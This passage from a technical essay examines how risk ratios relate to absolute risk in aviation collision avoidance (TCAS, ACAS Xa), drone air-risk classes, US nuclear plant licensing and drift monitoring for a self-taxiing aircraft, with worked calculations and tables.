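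ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories overall. Simulated pilots respond the same way no matter how many alerts they have received, but EUROCONTROL warns that frequent false alerts can lead real pilots to ignore advisories. If fewer alerts make pilots more willing to respond, the improvement in operation could be larger than the logic ratio indicates. EUROCONTROL concluded that ACAS Xa was acceptable for European operations and recommended monitoring it in service.

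A ratio against TCAS can in principle be converted into a ratio against no system by multiplication:

risk with ACAS Xa / risk with no system = (risk with ACAS Xa / risk with TCAS) × (risk with TCAS / risk with no system)

The two factors can be multiplied only if they are based on the same encounters and the same assumptions about pilots. The 16% to 24% gain applies to a European mixture of encounters, including some with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. The 1.59% from Lincoln Laboratory applies to American encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond. The product of these two figures would be very small and would not describe either airspace.

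## Aircraft collision avoidance: what the risk ratio left out

The ICAO panel's safety objectives for TCAS included the limits per flight hour that the panel set aside in 1993 and caps on unresolved and induced collisions as proportions of the existing risk. According to Carpenter, the panel in effect dropped all these objectives, because meeting them depended more on how the authorities ran an airspace than on how engineers built TCAS. The same unit with the same software might meet a limit per flight hour in quiet airspace but exceed it where controllers often have aircraft climb to just below others.

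The panel published a rough forecast instead. Of every 100 collisions that would happen without TCAS, the system would prevent 93, and it would cause 4 new ones. It would fail to prevent the other 7, 4 because of its logic and 3 because it did not track the other aircraft. The panel assumed that pilots would always obey the system, and Carpenter describes the forecast as a compromise between estimates for different airspaces. The panel concluded that TCAS should significantly reduce the risk of collision as long as enough aircraft carried transponders. ICAO developed its standards on that basis and made the system mandatory. The standards limit the risk ratio but set no maximum number of collisions per flight hour.

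### The case for stopping at the ratio

Someone choosing between flying with TCAS and without it only needs to know which is safer. The aircraft, routes and controllers are the same either way, so a risk ratio below 1 is enough to justify choosing TCAS, whatever the absolute risk.

*Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM environment* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006) bases this case on the rule that air traffic control must meet its target level of safety without help from TCAS. Carpenter applies the same reasoning to new air traffic procedures. He says planners should first decide whether a procedure is safe without TCAS, and then check that TCAS would still reduce the risk under it. If TCAS would not, he thinks pilots should fly the procedure without TCAS, because giving up a safe improvement for the sake of a backup system would be irrational. In 2022 ICAO also used a relative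 figure to justify ACAS Xa, which it expected to reduce the probability of an NMAC by about 20% compared with TCAS version 7.1.

The claim that air traffic control meets its target is about absolute risk, so the risk ratio cannot support it. Raynaud and Arino cite a European ceiling of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. They estimated the collision rate without TCAS in high-altitude European airspace at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate is too rough, and the definitions differ too much, to show that Europe was over the ceiling. But it leaves no obvious margin, and if air traffic control misses its target, the size of the risk that remains with TCAS does matter.

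### Carpenter's reservations

Carpenter wrote his review for the manager of EUROCONTROL's TCAS programme. He has no doubt that TCAS makes flying safer, but he points out that the risk ratio measures the efficacy of TCAS, not the safety of flight. In an airspace with 10 collisions a year, everyone would understand a ratio of 0.1 to mean one collision a year. Real airspaces have very few collisions, and once aircraft carry TCAS, nobody can count the ones it prevented. Operating experience therefore cannot confirm the ratio, which still rests on theoretical work done before TCAS came into use. TCAS will also be involved in most of the remaining collisions, and investigators may be unable to tell whether it caused a collision or failed to prevent it.

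Carpenter's other reservation is that the most advanced methods need the existing collision rate and their results are very sensitive to it. He finds this ironic because the first studies managed without the rate. The European ACASA project set it at 3 collisions per 100 million flight hours. The project team described this as the most realistic assumption in the absence of clear evidence, but did not claim that it was correct. Carpenter says that nobody had commented on the assumption a year after publication.

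### Why the ratio depends on the collision rate

Let B be the rate of collisions per flight hour without TCAS, U the share of those collisions that TCAS fails to prevent, and I the rate per flight hour of the collisions that it induces. The collision rate with TCAS is then U × B + I, and dividing by B gives

risk ratio = U + I/B

The unresolved part of the ratio stays the same when B changes, but the induced part grows as B falls. ACASA found a ratio of 0.299 for European airspace, of which 0.045 was induced. U is therefore 0.254, and with B at 3 × 10⁻⁸, I is 0.045 × 3 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In the table, U and I stay at these values while B varies.

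| Collisions per billion flight hours without TCAS (B) | Risk ratio | Collisions per billion flight hours with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.26 | 78 |
| 30 (ACASA's assumption) | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

TCAS does more harm than good when B falls below the value at which U + I/B = 1. That value is I/(1 − U) = 1.35 × 10⁻⁹/0.746, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a seventeenth of the rate that ACASA assumed. Carpenter likewise remarks that a perfectly safe airspace would not need TCAS and might be better off without it, but he adds that nobody has yet found an airspace where TCAS is not expected to help.

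The table also shows that a higher ratio need not mean a more dangerous airspace. As B falls from 300 to 3, the ratio nearly triples, but collisions with TCAS in use fall by a factor of 37.

All of this assumes that U and I stay fixed while B changes. Carpenter gives a reason for treating I as fixed. Induced collisions come from encounters that are difficult for TCAS and would have ended safely without it, so their number should not depend on how many collisions there would otherwise have been. That is plausible if, for example, controllers become better at spotting aircraft on a collision course. But if traffic decreases, there will be fewer encounters of every kind, so I will fall along with B and the ratio may hardly change. U may change too, because the conflicts that good controllers still miss may be harder for TCAS than the ones they catch.

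The formula does not contradict the earlier finding that the encounter rate cancels out of a risk ratio. Let λ be the number of encounters per flight hour, q₀ the fraction that would end in a collision without TCAS, and i the fraction that end in an induced collision. Then

I/B = (λ × i)/(λ × q₀) = i/q₀

The encounter rate λ still cancels, but q₀ does not. Radar recordings give a poor estimate of q₀ because very few recorded aircraft pass that close. ACASA had to base many features of its encounter model on small samples, so it adjusted the collision rate separately to match general experience.

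The same dependence makes it risky to convert an induced ratio into a rate. Carpenter warns against multiplying the panel's 4% figure for induced collisions by an assumed existing rate of one collision per million flight hours, and concluding that TCAS causes 4 collisions per 100 million flight hours. The 4% holds only for the collision rates built into the panel's models, and nobody knew what those were. When modellers lowered the built-in rate, the induced share went up. The conversion works for ACASA because the project chose B itself.

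ACASA's value of I covers only the two aircraft in an encounter, but TCAS can also send an aircraft towards a third. The project searched six months of radar data for such cases and found that, in busy airspace, TCAS gave advisories against two aircraft in rapid succession about 1.7 times per 100,000 flight hours. Only two of these encounters were informative about the risk. On this limited evidence, the rate of induced collisions in multiple-aircraft encounters was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, an upper limit eleven times as high as I. If the true rate were at that limit, the value of B below which TCAS does net harm would rise to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, not far below the value assumed for B.

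Carpenter expects the true rate to be much lower, because TCAS would also act in the second encounter. He cites an incident over Switzerland in September 2000, when one aircraft's climb set off a chain of three encounters among four aircraft and TCAS resolved all three. Later simulations by Raynaud and Arino support him, with a risk ratio of about 6% for high-altitude encounters involving several aircraft. They estimated that such encounters occur about once in 500,000 flight hours.

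The ratio can change even when TCAS has not, so Raynaud and Arino recommend always reporting the underlying risk next to it. Their results cover European airspace between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where the minimum vertical separation had been halved to 1,000 feet in 2002. TCAS reduced the collision rate there from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a ratio of 1.7%. About a third of the remaining risk was induced, so I is roughly 10⁻¹⁰. If I stayed at that level, the collision rate without TCAS would have to be about 170 times lower before TCAS did more harm than good. The margin is much wider than in ACASA's average for the whole airspace, because nearly all aircraft at these heights carry TCAS and fewer of them are climbing or descending.

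### The United States and Europe

Raynaud and Arino also caution that ratios alone cannot show which of two airspaces is safer. Espindle and colleagues' figures for TCAS version 7.0 against aircraft without TCAS are a good example.

| | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.0163 | 0.0023 |
| Probability of an NMAC per encounter, without TCAS | 0.0032 | 0.0028 |
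| NMACs per flight hour, without TCAS | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Risk ratio | 12.46% | 23.1% |
| NMACs per flight hour, with TCAS | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row is the product of the encounter rate, the NMAC probability and the risk ratio. TCAS removes a larger share of the risk in the United States, but the remaining NMAC rate there is still more than four times the European one, at about one in 154,000 flight hours compared with one in 670,000.

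The formula also helps explain the gap between the two ratios. The sevenfold difference in encounter rates cancels out, and the NMAC probabilities per encounter are nearly the same. Even if the European ratio were all induced risk, raising the probability from 0.0028 to 0.0032 would lower the ratio only from 23.1% to 20.2%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the kinds of encounter in each model.

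The absolute figures warrant more caution than the ratios. The European model uses about a million flight hours, compared with 24 million for the US model, and its data come from southern England and France, with a larger share of traffic near airports. About 90% of the US encounters happened below roughly 10,000 feet, compared with about 60% of the European ones. Much of the American traffic at these heights is private aircraft flying by sight, which need no clearance from a controller. American rules also let airline crews take over responsibility for separation when they can see the other aircraft, so aircraft may deliberately and safely pass close to each other. Espindle and colleagues expect the NMAC rate for airliners between major airports to be well below the average.

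Converting a count of NMACs into collisions can give a figure that is far too high. European analysts generally count one collision for every ten NMACs, because they assume that only luck separates two aircraft that pass so close. About 0.26% of the 393,077 encounters in the US radar data were NMACs, or roughly 1,000 in nine months. The European rule would therefore predict about 100 collisions, but far fewer occurred. The rule apparently does not hold where pilots keep clear of each other by eye. The US figure may still be a fair count of close passes.

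### The flaws in version 7.0

TCAS version 7.0 had two weaknesses that barely showed in the risk ratio. The first was that it failed to reverse some advisories. Chabert and Drévillon (2008), in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, explain that version 7.0 could not reverse an advisory while the two aircraft were changing altitude but stayed at the same altitude as each other. If both descended at about the same speed, the reversal could come too late or not at all. A EUROCONTROL project predicted this from simulations in early 2000.

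On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west were approaching each other over Überlingen at 36,000 feet. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. As they began to descend, their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they kept following the controller. The Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew descended faster although their TCAS now called for a steeper climb. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew had also followed a TCAS instruction to descend faster. The aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so neither unit reversed its advisory, and they collided at 34,890 feet.

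This was probably an induced collision under the definitions used in simulations. The aircraft met 1,110 feet below the Boeing's original altitude, so if the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had flown the same path, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. Reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb might still have prevented the accident.

The second weakness was the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant reducing the rate of climb or descent, although its wording did not specify this. In 2003 the crew of an Airbus A320 over France, climbing at 3,300 feet per minute, received this instruction with a limit of 1,000 feet per minute. They increased their rate of climb to more than 6,000 feet per minute, overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet and passed another A320 with 300 feet of vertical and 0.8 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Simulations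 showed that if they had slowed their climb as instructed, the other crew would not have received a resolution advisory. Several European airlines found that their pilots responded in the wrong direction to nearly 5% of these instructions.

Chabert and Drévillon estimated the collision risk from each weakness by dividing the number of known events by the flight hours in which they occurred, then multiplying by the chance that such an event ends in a collision. To estimate that chance, they compared the dimensions of an NMAC with the average distances between the aircraft in known events, and assumed one collision per ten NMACs.

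| | Late or missing reversal | Response in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 in 422,661 flight hours | 15 in 3.93 million flight hours |
| Events per flight hour | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of a collision per event | 0.0046 | 0.0014 |
| Collisions per flight hour | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The two risks add up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one collision every three years in European airspace. The tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the estimated risk was more than 25 times the tolerable rate.

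Most of that figure depends on two events. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) dates the estimate of their frequency to the middle of 2002, around the time of the Überlingen collision. With a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. If everything else in the calculation is right, the combined risk could be anywhere from one collision every ten years to one a year. Even one every ten years is about eight times the tolerable rate.

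The estimate fell when more data became available. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) added 3.4 million flight hours of British and French radar data from 2009, in which analysts found two events of each kind. The new estimate was 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or one collision every seven and a half years, which was about ten times the tolerable rate.

These figures do not fit well with ACASA's. Its ratio and assumed collision rate imply 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour with TCAS from all causes, but the 2008 estimate attributes three times as many to two weaknesses alone. That is nearly as many as ACASA assumed for an airspace with no TCAS. Even the 2010 estimate is slightly higher than ACASA's total. The studies may cover somewhat different traffic, but it is more likely that at least one of the absolute figures is badly wrong.

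Version 7.1 corrected both weaknesses, yet in the US simulations it lowered the ratio against aircraft without TCAS only from 12.46% to 12.29%, because the ratio averages over all encounters and very few of them involve a failed reversal. But when NMACs are numerous, even a small share of them can be a large number. Espindle and colleagues calculated that staying with version 7.0 would allow 105 NMACs per billion flight hours that version 7.1 would have prevented, while upgrading would allow only 1.6 that version 7.0 would have prevented. At one collision per ten NMACs, the difference is about 10 collisions per billion flight hours, or ten times the tolerable rate. That rule overestimates collisions in American traffic, but even if its estimate is ten times too high, the weaknesses alone would cause collisions at the full tolerable rate.

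Regulators acted on the absolute estimate. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) cites the estimate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and concludes that version 7.0 poses an unacceptable safety risk. EUROCONTROL's lower estimate was more than a year old by then, but it would have supported the same conclusion.

Chabert and Drévillon expected version 7.1 to reduce the risk to one collision every 12 years once all aircraft carried it. With the 12.5 million flight hours a year that they assumed for Europe, this is 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, more than six times the limit on equipment failures they had used to judge version 7.0. Version 7.1 would also have failed if judged by that limit alone, although some of the remaining risk may come from pilots who ignore their advisories, which the limit does not obviously cover. The case for installing version 7.1 was that it would cut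 the risk to a quarter.

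## Drones and nuclear plants: relative measures tied to absolute limits

ICAO could set a limit on the risk ratio of TCAS alone because air traffic control has to keep aircraft safely apart even without TCAS. A small drone often flies where no controller separates it from other aircraft, and its pilot may be too far away to see them. European regulators therefore start with a limit on collisions per flight hour, and the drone needs a risk ratio low enough to stay under that limit. US regulators of nuclear power plants also combine relative and absolute measures. When a plant's owner wants to change its equipment or procedures, the regulators consider both the risk the change would add and the risk the plant already has.

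### Air-risk classes for drones

The European method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its latest version in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The air-risk part covers collisions with crewed aircraft but not yet collisions between drones.

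The target level of safety is fewer than 10⁻⁷ mid-air collisions per flight hour where pilots keep clear of each other by eye, which is mostly in uncontrolled airspace. Where air traffic control provides separation, the target is 10⁻⁹. JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. The absolute limit therefore comes from a comparison. The British regulator also takes its target from JARUS, and the two are working on newer accident data, according to UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

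An operator first finds the air-risk class of the planned flight, which depends on altitude, whether the airspace is controlled, whether an airport is nearby and whether the ground below is urban or rural. In the lowest class, ARC-a, the operator can generally expect to meet no crewed aircraft. Collision risk rises through ARC-b and ARC-c to ARC-d. Operators can move down a class by limiting where or when they fly.

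The crew or the drone must deal with the remaining risk during the flight. In every class, EASA considers it sufficient for a pilot or observers to watch the sky around the drone. If the drone flies beyond their sight, it usually needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft by camera, radar or radio and steers clear of them. The system's required performance is low in ARC-b, medium in ARC-c and high in ARC-d.

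The first edition of the SORA's annex on these systems also gave a number for each level. The Fukushima Robot Test Field's *無人航空機の運航リスク評価ガイドライン* (2022), a Japanese guideline based on that edition, gives maximum ratios of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1. It describes them as indications of the degree of risk and notes that the SORA had not yet clarified them.

### From a target to a required ratio

If a drone with no means of avoiding other aircraft would have B collisions per flight hour, the ratio it needs is

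required risk ratio = target level of safety / B

The radar studies of TCAS can supply a rough B. In the European encounter model, aircraft without TCAS had 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ NMACs per flight hour. At one collision per ten NMACs, B is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. A target of 10⁻⁷ then requires a ratio of

10⁻⁷ / (6.4 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.16

The American model had 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ NMACs per flight hour. If one NMAC in ten is again assumed to end in a collision, B is 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the required ratio drops to 0.019, which is close to what TCAS achieves when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond. But one in ten is far too many for American traffic. At one in a hundred, the required ratio is 0.19. The value chosen for this one conversion factor can therefore determine whether a modest system is enough or the drone needs an extremely good one. These rates come from crewed aircraft and only illustrate the calculation. B could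 be very different for drones near the ground.

Turning the formula around shows what the SORA ratios would imply if they came from the 10⁻⁷ target.

| Air-risk class | Required performance | Maximum risk ratio | Highest B that meets 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-b | Low | 0.66 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ARC-c | Medium | 0.33 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ARC-d | High | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The values of B in the table differ by less than a factor of seven across the three classes of airspace. This range is narrow, given that average encounter rates in the American and European radar models differ by a factor of seven.

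With the 10⁻⁹ target, a risk ratio of 0.1 is enough only if B, the collision risk without the drone's own system, is at most 10⁻⁸. If B would be 10⁻⁶ without controllers, they have to prevent 99% of the collisions, and the drone's system has to prevent 90% of the rest. Multiplying the two reductions assumes that the system works just as well in the encounters that controllers miss.

EASA does not claim to know B for a given flight. It calls the air-risk class a qualitative classification of how often a drone would meet a crewed aircraft, and warns that the actual risk in a particular place "could be much different". The classes are meant to be cautious, but an authority can raise the class of an airspace if it thinks the class is not cautious enough. It can also study the local traffic and publish a risk map for operators to use instead.

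The method can work with only an upper bound on B. If B is lower than assumed, a system that leaves the same share of collisions unresolved and causes no more of its own will result in fewer collisions. A regulator can establish an upper bound more easily than the exact rate, for example from the busiest hours over a region. But if B is three times the assumed maximum, a drone that exactly meets its required ratio will have three times the permitted collision rate.

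### Measuring the ratio for a drone

The standards body ASTM has written F3442, a specification for detect-and-avoid systems on small drones. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), applies to airspace that JARUS classes as low or medium risk. The 2023 edition states the assumption that drones there rarely encounter crewed aircraft. The ratios it requires therefore depend on exposure.

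ASTM measures performance with one risk ratio for near-collisions and another for "loss of well clear", which occurs when an aircraft comes inside a wider safety margin around the drone. Losses of well clear are more frequent than near-collisions but a less direct measure of collision risk. A companion guide by ASTM (2026) describes how a manufacturer obtains the ratios by checking models of the system's parts against flight tests, then using the models in fast simulations like those for TCAS.

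The ratio depends on the sensor, the drone and the traffic together. National Research Council Canada tested three sensors in flight and concluded that each installation of a sensor on a particular drone, in a particular airspace, needs its own assessment (*Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, 2024). A camera may detect an aircraft in time for an agile drone to avoid it but too late for a slower one, and traffic that mostly approaches from behind may never enter the camera's field of view.

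ASTM is working on the next edition. Its plan, *Revision of F3442-25*, lists "Refining the Risk Ratios" as the first task and includes a review of research on how well pilots see and avoid other aircraft. The crewed aircraft's pilot may also prevent the collision. If the baseline ignores this, B is too high and the drone has to meet a stricter ratio than the target requires.

### The two-way test for nuclear plants

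Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear plant with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment failures and human errors could turn events such as a broken pipe or a power cut into an accident. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the combined frequency of all accident sequences that damage the reactor core. The large early release frequency (LERF) covers only accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early.

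A single plant's operating record is too short to check these results. By the calculation for failure-free operation, a reactor would have to run for 30,000 years without core damage to show that its CDF is below 10⁻⁴ per year.

*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such models. In February 2026, the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed this revision as the latest. The guide applies when a plant's owner asks to change its licence conditions. The outcome depends on how much the change would increase the plant's core damage frequency (CDF) and, for some increases, on the plant's total CDF.

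| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Condition on the plant's total CDF |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | None |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | No calculation required, but the owner should look for ways to lower the total if it may be considerably above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The owner must reasonably show that it is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC does not normally consider the change |

The limits for LERF are all ten times lower, and a change has to meet both sets. The limits on the total, like the absolute limit for drones, are based on a comparison. They come from the NRC's safety goals, which hold the risk from nuclear plants to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

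Suppose the owners of two plants each ask for more time to repair an emergency diesel generator, which powers the cooling pumps if the grid fails. At each plant the generator would be out of service for 60 more hours a year, which would add 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the CDF. Plant A's CDF is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and plant B's is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC would consider the change at plant A but not at plant B.

A test based on the risk ratio would have favoured plant B. The change multiplies the risk by 1.13 at plant A and by only 1.03 at plant B, because plant B's risk is already so high. If regulators limited the ratio alone, the most dangerous plants could add the most risk.

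The limits are not sharp, and the NRC reviews a request more closely the nearer it comes to one of them. To win approval, a plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and its owner must monitor the effects of the change. Owners must also track the cumulative effect of changes, since ten changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each fall into the lowest band but together add 9 × 10⁻⁶.

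The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases and still protect the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry. While the guide was still a draft, NRC staff also feared that they and plant owners would spend their time on changes "so small that they cannot be meaningfully estimated" (NRC 1997).

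### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Nuclear engineers use two ratios to rank the parts of a plant by importance. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the CDF would rise if the part were certain to fail:

risk achievement worth = CDF with the part failed / normal CDF

Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the CDF would fall if the part never failed:

risk reduction worth = normal CDF / CDF with a perfect part

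Both are at least 1 for a part that protects the plant. The invented generators above could have these values:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal CDF | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CDF with a perfect generator | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CDF with the generator failed all year | 6.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.14 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Risk achievement worth | 20.8 | 5.95 |

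A high risk achievement worth means engineers must keep the part working, while a high risk reduction worth means they could lower the risk substantially by improving it. A valve that almost never fails can have a risk achievement worth of 20 and a risk reduction worth barely above 1. Engineers would gain little by replacing it with a better valve, but neglecting its maintenance could greatly increase the risk.

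Risk achievement worth can also be used to estimate the effect of the longer repairs. For a part out of service for a fraction f of the year, the added CDF is about (risk achievement worth − 1) × normal CDF × f. At plant A this is 19.8 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 60/8,760, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The result for plant B is the same, although its generator's risk achievement worth is less than a third as large. The two generators prevent the same amount of core damage. The one at plant B looks less important only because the plant has more risk from other sources. Engineers should therefore not use these ratios to compare parts of different plants without also considering each plant's core damage frequency.

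### Are risk models better at comparisons than at totals?

Risk analysts often defend their models by arguing that comparing risks is more reliable than estimating total risk, because the same errors affect both sides of the comparison. The NRC partly agrees, and expects fewer doubts about the model to matter when a decision depends only on the change in risk and the change affects only part of the model. Whether an error cancels out depends on the kind of error and how the analyst makes the comparison.

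Suppose the model for plant A leaves out earthquakes, which add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the plant's true CDF, and the generator makes no difference in an earthquake. The model's total CDF is then far too low, but the increase it gives for longer repairs, 4 × 10⁻⁶, is still correct. Its risk ratio is too high, at 1.13 instead of 84/80, or 1.05.

Suppose instead that every accident in the model is really three times as frequent as the model predicts. The ratio of 1.13 is still correct, but the true increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is large enough that the NRC would not normally consider the change.

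| Error common to both sides | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits a risk that the change does not affect | Correct | Too far from 1 |
| All frequencies are wrong by the same factor | Wrong by that factor | Correct |

Importance measures are ratios, so they are subject to the first kind of error. The NRC warns about this when analysts add up results for different hazards, because they often model fires or earthquakes with more pessimistic assumptions than ordinary equipment failures. If an exaggerated fire risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵ doubled plant A's CDF, the generator's risk achievement worth would drop from 20.8 to 10.9, even though the generator would be as important as before.

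Neither kind of comparison is reliable when the change affects something outside the model. Many assessments cover a reactor only at full power. Suppose the owner of plant A moves 60 hours of generator maintenance into a period when the reactor is shut down. The model shows risk falling by 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the change passes the test without anyone checking the total risk. But fuel in a shut-down reactor still needs cooling, and other equipment may be out for repair at the same time. If having the generator out of service adds 7 × 10⁻⁶ during the shutdown, the plant's true risk rises by 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of falling.

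The same could happen with a cut in maintenance staff. The NRC notes that analysts cannot yet calculate how a plant's management affects its risk, so the model might show savings with no added danger. It advises owners to design a change so that it does not affect anything missing from the analysis. It also warns them to look for harmful effects that the model does not measure, such as more work for the operators.

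Errors must also be the same before and after the change. If an analyst calculates the old risk with one model and the new risk with a better one, the difference between the models can be larger than the effect of the change. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that such a comparison was not valid for deciding whether a change needs the agency's approval. They said the owner must analyse both situations with the same method.

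The total remains the weaker part of the two-way test because any risk the model omits makes it too low by the full amount. An owner only has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴, so a rough estimate is enough if the margin is wide. Plant A's model could omit 7 × 10⁻⁵ of risk before the true total reached the limit. For a plant with a calculated CDF of 9 × 10⁻⁵, a single overlooked hazard could push the true total over the limit, and the NRC expects a much more convincing argument that the omitted risk is small.

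In July 2026 the NRC proposed to give calculated changes in risk a larger role. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plant owners use changes in core damage frequency and large early release frequency to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or equipment malfunctions. If the modification also met the other criteria, owners could make it without asking the NRC first. The risk model used to calculate the changes would have to cover the modification completely, and the NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application.

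## A self-taxiing aircraft: the risk ratio as a warning of drift

The NRC's two-way test applies when a plant's owner plans a change and asks for permission. Operators also change how they use a system without asking anyone, often in small steps that seem harmless. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a risk ratio that would reveal the combined effect of such steps. Both work at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their baseline is the level of risk that a regulator approved before the system went into service:

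risk ratio = current estimate of the risk / approved baseline

The risk ratio for the self-taxiing aircraft compares the same system at two times, whereas the ratio for TCAS compares flying with a system and without it. For the aircraft, a value above 1 means that the estimated risk has risen since approval.

### Practical drift

Safety specialists call a gradual departure from the approved level of risk practical drift when it happens because operators trade a little safety for better performance. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to spend less time on its runways, so the operator lets each aircraft stray slightly further from the centreline before a backup takes over. No accident follows, the new limit becomes normal, and months later the operator relaxes another one. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit, which generally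 adds risk but is not always unsafe.

The lack of accidents is poor evidence that nothing has changed because, by the 3/n bound, an ordinary operating record is far too short to test such a low accident rate.

Before deployment, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of it describes the chains of events that could lead to an accident and the barriers, which are measures meant to interrupt them. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed. A risk model combines the integrities with the probabilities of the initial events to give the probability of the accident.

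Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller steers it along the centreline. The accident to avoid is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. They consider one scenario, taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind.

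The chain of events in this scenario can start with a controller malfunction or with centreline markings that are hard to see. Four barriers are meant to keep the aircraft close to the centreline. One of them, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft has strayed too far or for too long. If all four fail, emergency braking is the last barrier before an overrun.

### From ten operations to a ratio

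In development, the perception failover fails 8 of 32 tests. Denney and Pai model its integrity with a beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the numbers of successes and failures. The distribution's mean is 24/32, or 0.75.

The operator then relaxes this barrier, so that the aircraft strays further before the network disengages. In the next ten operations, the failover misses its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai insist on counting misses against the original requirement, because counting against the relaxed one would hide the change that the count is supposed to detect.

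Bayesian updating of a beta distribution only requires adding the new counts to the old:

integrity = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

The four failures also mean that the markings were obscured at least four times, so the estimated probability of obscured markings rises from 10/200, or 0.05, to (10 + 4)/(200 + 10), or 0.067. With both new values, the risk model gives an overrun probability of 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per operation instead of 1.60 × 10⁻⁵, a risk ratio of 1.49.

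Aviation authorities usually sort risks into a matrix with five categories of probability and five of severity. The increase is too small to move the overrun into another category, so an assessor who looked only at the matrix would see no change.

In the last step, the operator tolerates larger deviations from the centreline and applies the emergency brakes later. The integrity of the braking barrier falls to about 0.96, and the overrun probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

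| | Overrun probability per operation | Risk category | Ratio to approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | Low | 1 |
| Perception failover relaxed | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | Low | 1.49 |
| Emergency braking also relaxed | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Medium | 15 |

Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, but they divide by the probability after the first change. Relative to the approved baseline, the ratio is 15. The choice of denominator matters when measuring drift, because an operator who always compares the risk with its most recent value can let it grow indefinitely.

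They also suggest plotting the ratio over time and fitting a straight line, whose slope shows how fast the risk is changing.

### What cancels out

Nobody in this example has seen an aircraft leave the runway. Denney and Pai concede that people may reasonably doubt numerical estimates for such rare events, but they call relative measures like the risk ratio "a step towards circumventing those concerns".

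The arithmetic partly supports them. Nearly all the risk in the example follows one path, for which

risk = P(markings obscured) × P(perception failover fails) × P(the remaining barriers fail)

Only the first two factors have changed after the first step. The third cancels, which leaves

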